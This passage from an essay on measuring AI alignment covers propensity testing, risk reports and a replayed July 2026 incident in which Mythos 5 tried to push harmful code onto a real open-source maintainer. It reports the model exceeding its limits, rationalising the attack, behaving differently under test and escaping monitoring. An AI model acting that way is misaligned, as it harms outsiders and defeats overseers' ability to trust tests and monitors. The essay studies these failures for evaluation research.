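Testers can also sample risky contexts more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose long tasks with internet access make up 0.1% of uses. A random sample of 3,000 uses would include about three. If the tester instead runs 1,000 such tasks and sees 20 failures, the failure rate for these tasks is about 2%, and they add about 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate, or 200 failures in 10 million uses. But the tester has to know in advance which contexts are risky, and the July 2026 incident at AISI suggests that this can be hard to guess.

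### Measuring a tendency instead of counting failures

A failure rate depends on the mix of contexts in the test. Researchers who measure propensities hope to find a property of the model that also predicts its behaviour in other mixes. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, borrow their approach from the theory behind school exams, which gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. More ability is always better, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, it is dangerous for a model to resist every shutdown request or to shut down a hospital alarm because a burglar asks it to.

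They therefore give each question a band of acceptable propensities, from *b*ₗ to *b*ᵤ. The probability that a model with propensity θ answers correctly is

$$P=\frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2},\qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1$$

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, *r* is half the width of the band and *a* controls how steep its edges are. One factor in the numerator falls towards 0 when θ is too low and the other when it is too high. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band.

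One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the band runs from −3 to 1. If *a* is 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, one at 0 does so 90% of the time, one at 1 does so 54% and one at 2 does so 17%. Given a model's answers to a few hundred such questions, a program finds the θ that makes those answers most probable.

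Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on twelve models. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking, scoring −2.79. But when system prompts asked for levels of risk-taking from extreme caution to extreme recklessness, the requested and measured levels had correlations above 0.9 for most models. So θ describes a set of weights together with a system prompt, and an alignment claim that cites θ should name both.

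Adding propensity bands improved prediction slightly. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from the abilities the question demands and then from its propensity bands as well. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. On six existing benchmarks, the bands raised this score by 0.019 when the classifier had never seen the benchmark before, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models. When the classifier had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the bands raised the score by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. This pattern fits the idea that propensities carry over to new situations, but a gain of 0.019 is far from enough to predict rare failures.

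*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, need for power and psychopathy, with 8,376 multiple-choice questions. One language model wrote each question for a particular band, and another judged the band without being shown the intended one. On a seven-level scale, both ends of the band matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and came within one level for 83.2%. This checks only whether the two models interpret the instructions alike. Nobody has yet used the battery to show that, for example, a measured need for power predicts what an agent does on a long task. Survey answers have been a poor guide to behaviour in other studies, which is a reason to wait for such evidence before relying on the battery's scores to predict behaviour.

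Romero and colleagues cite the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI as one reason to measure propensities. The code treats a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, as a possible source of large-scale risk, and it lists misalignment with human intent as one such propensity. This fits the average claim best, because a propensity is a tendency of a particular model and allows for exceptions. A regulator who wanted to rule out a single catastrophic failure would have to ask for more than a claim about propensities.

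### A conclusion about risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Part of the case is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models covered, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system. Anthropic gives four arguments for this, which draw on different distributions. One is about earlier Anthropic models, which had different training recipes and weights. Another is about adversarially designed training processes, and a third is about the processes that produced the models covered. Only the fourth, an assessment of how these models behave in tests, samples the weights that the conclusion is about.

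Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" overall. Combining arguments this way is reasonable if they could go wrong independently. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and each of two tests would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. Passing one test lowers the probability of misalignment to about 5%, and passing both lowers it to about 1%. But if the second test misses exactly the models that the first one misses, the probability stays at 5%. A misaligned model that can recognise tests might pass both for that reason. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case, along with the possibility that propensities change suddenly as models get larger, which would weaken the argument from earlier models.

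The report treats "context-dependent" misalignment separately. The distinction is roughly the one between the bad models in case C and the models in case B. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low and that its safeguards would probably limit it, but doesn't argue that this kind is very unlikely.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

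So a conclusion about risk can be right even if all five alignment claims are false. A model with bad values that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little catastrophic risk, but that would change once it or its successor became capable enough, even if its values stayed the same. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they add a second opinion on the evidence but no new samples of behaviour. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

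### Replaying an incident

AISI's investigation starts instead from an actual failure. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code past the maintainer of a real open-source project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate also applies only to this exercise, whose conditions AISI's *Incident Report* describes as "deliberately permissive".

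In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model had honestly mistaken the maintainer for a simulated person, since it had called the maintainer a simulated "persona". They took the summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

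With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The formula for clean results, applied in reverse, gives a true rate of continuing in that situation of at least 89%, with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

With the same weights and the same evidence, the model's good behaviour when answering a question didn't carry over to a long task. This matters for anyone who tests values by asking questions. Five of the six other models in the comparison showed a similar gap, but the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

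Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than the other models for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. All the clearly bad arguments supported carrying on with the task. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they have no access to the training process and call their evidence for this indirect.

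The replays sample repeated continuations of one transcript, so they are good evidence about what these models do from that point but weak evidence about anything else. For this reason, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider and, for runs in which it stopped before trying, the main reason in its written reasoning.

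| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
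| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5's zero is better evidence of good values than GPT-5.5's. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, so it might well deliver harmful code where that is easier. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs put an upper bound of 1% on its rate of delivering harmful code, or about 3% if we count only the 100 different challenges. But newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test.

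They conclude that such attacks are a broader phenomenon and not a freak event, and 100 varied challenges support that for cybersecurity exercises. They don't claim to have shown it for other kinds of work, and the challenges aren't a sample of what users ask for, so the results don't give a failure rate for Mythos 5 in ordinary use. They do settle the stricter claims, because one input that leads to such an attack is enough to refute them. Mythos 5 in fact received an input that led it to attack a real person's project, so it wasn't practically aligned.

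### Averages, worst cases and models that recognise tests

People accept average claims about most things they depend on. Drugs have side effects and lorries crash, and regulators compare the rate and severity of the harm with the benefit. Developers can measure an average and use it to compare the safety of different models. Hardly any model would pass a worst-case test, since determined attackers keep finding jailbreaks. A rule that demanded full alignment would therefore not distinguish a model that fails once in a billion uses from one that fails every day. Developers can also catch many failures with monitoring and undo the damage.

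But averages work well for drugs partly because patients' side effects are mostly independent. Copies of a model share their weights, so they can fail together. In case A, refusals would be scattered evenly over a million copies. In case B, a news event that put the same bad context in front of every copy could make them all refuse on the same day, even though the average rate over the year is the same. An attacker can have a similar effect, because a prompt that would turn up once in a billion ordinary uses becomes common once someone posts it online. If one failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, an acceptable average rate offers little reassurance.

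The alignment claim developers need to support should therefore depend on how the model is used. A claim about average behaviour is enough for a model that drafts emails. A model that runs unsupervised with access to critical systems needs something closer to practical alignment, at least for the few behaviours that nobody could undo. Clean tests alone can't establish this, so developers also have to restrict the inputs the model receives and the actions it can take, which makes the claim easier to satisfy.

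Both kinds of claim are harder to support if models can recognise tests, because test results are then no longer a sample of behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, and otherwise fails at a rate *f*. Testers will see a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*f*. If *r* is 99%, then 3,000 clean tests, which seemed to limit the failure rate to 0.1%, limit *f* only to about 10%, and if *r* is 100%, they don't limit it at all.

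This objection counts against good results much more than bad ones. Recognising a test of its values gives a model no reason to misbehave. A model might still take a harmful action because it thinks nothing around it is real, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its figure of 32% is hard to interpret. But models also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that in 0.76% of its real work inside the company, a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

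Developers can partly avoid this problem by sampling real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But monitoring can also miss attacks. In a similar incident of its own, Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.
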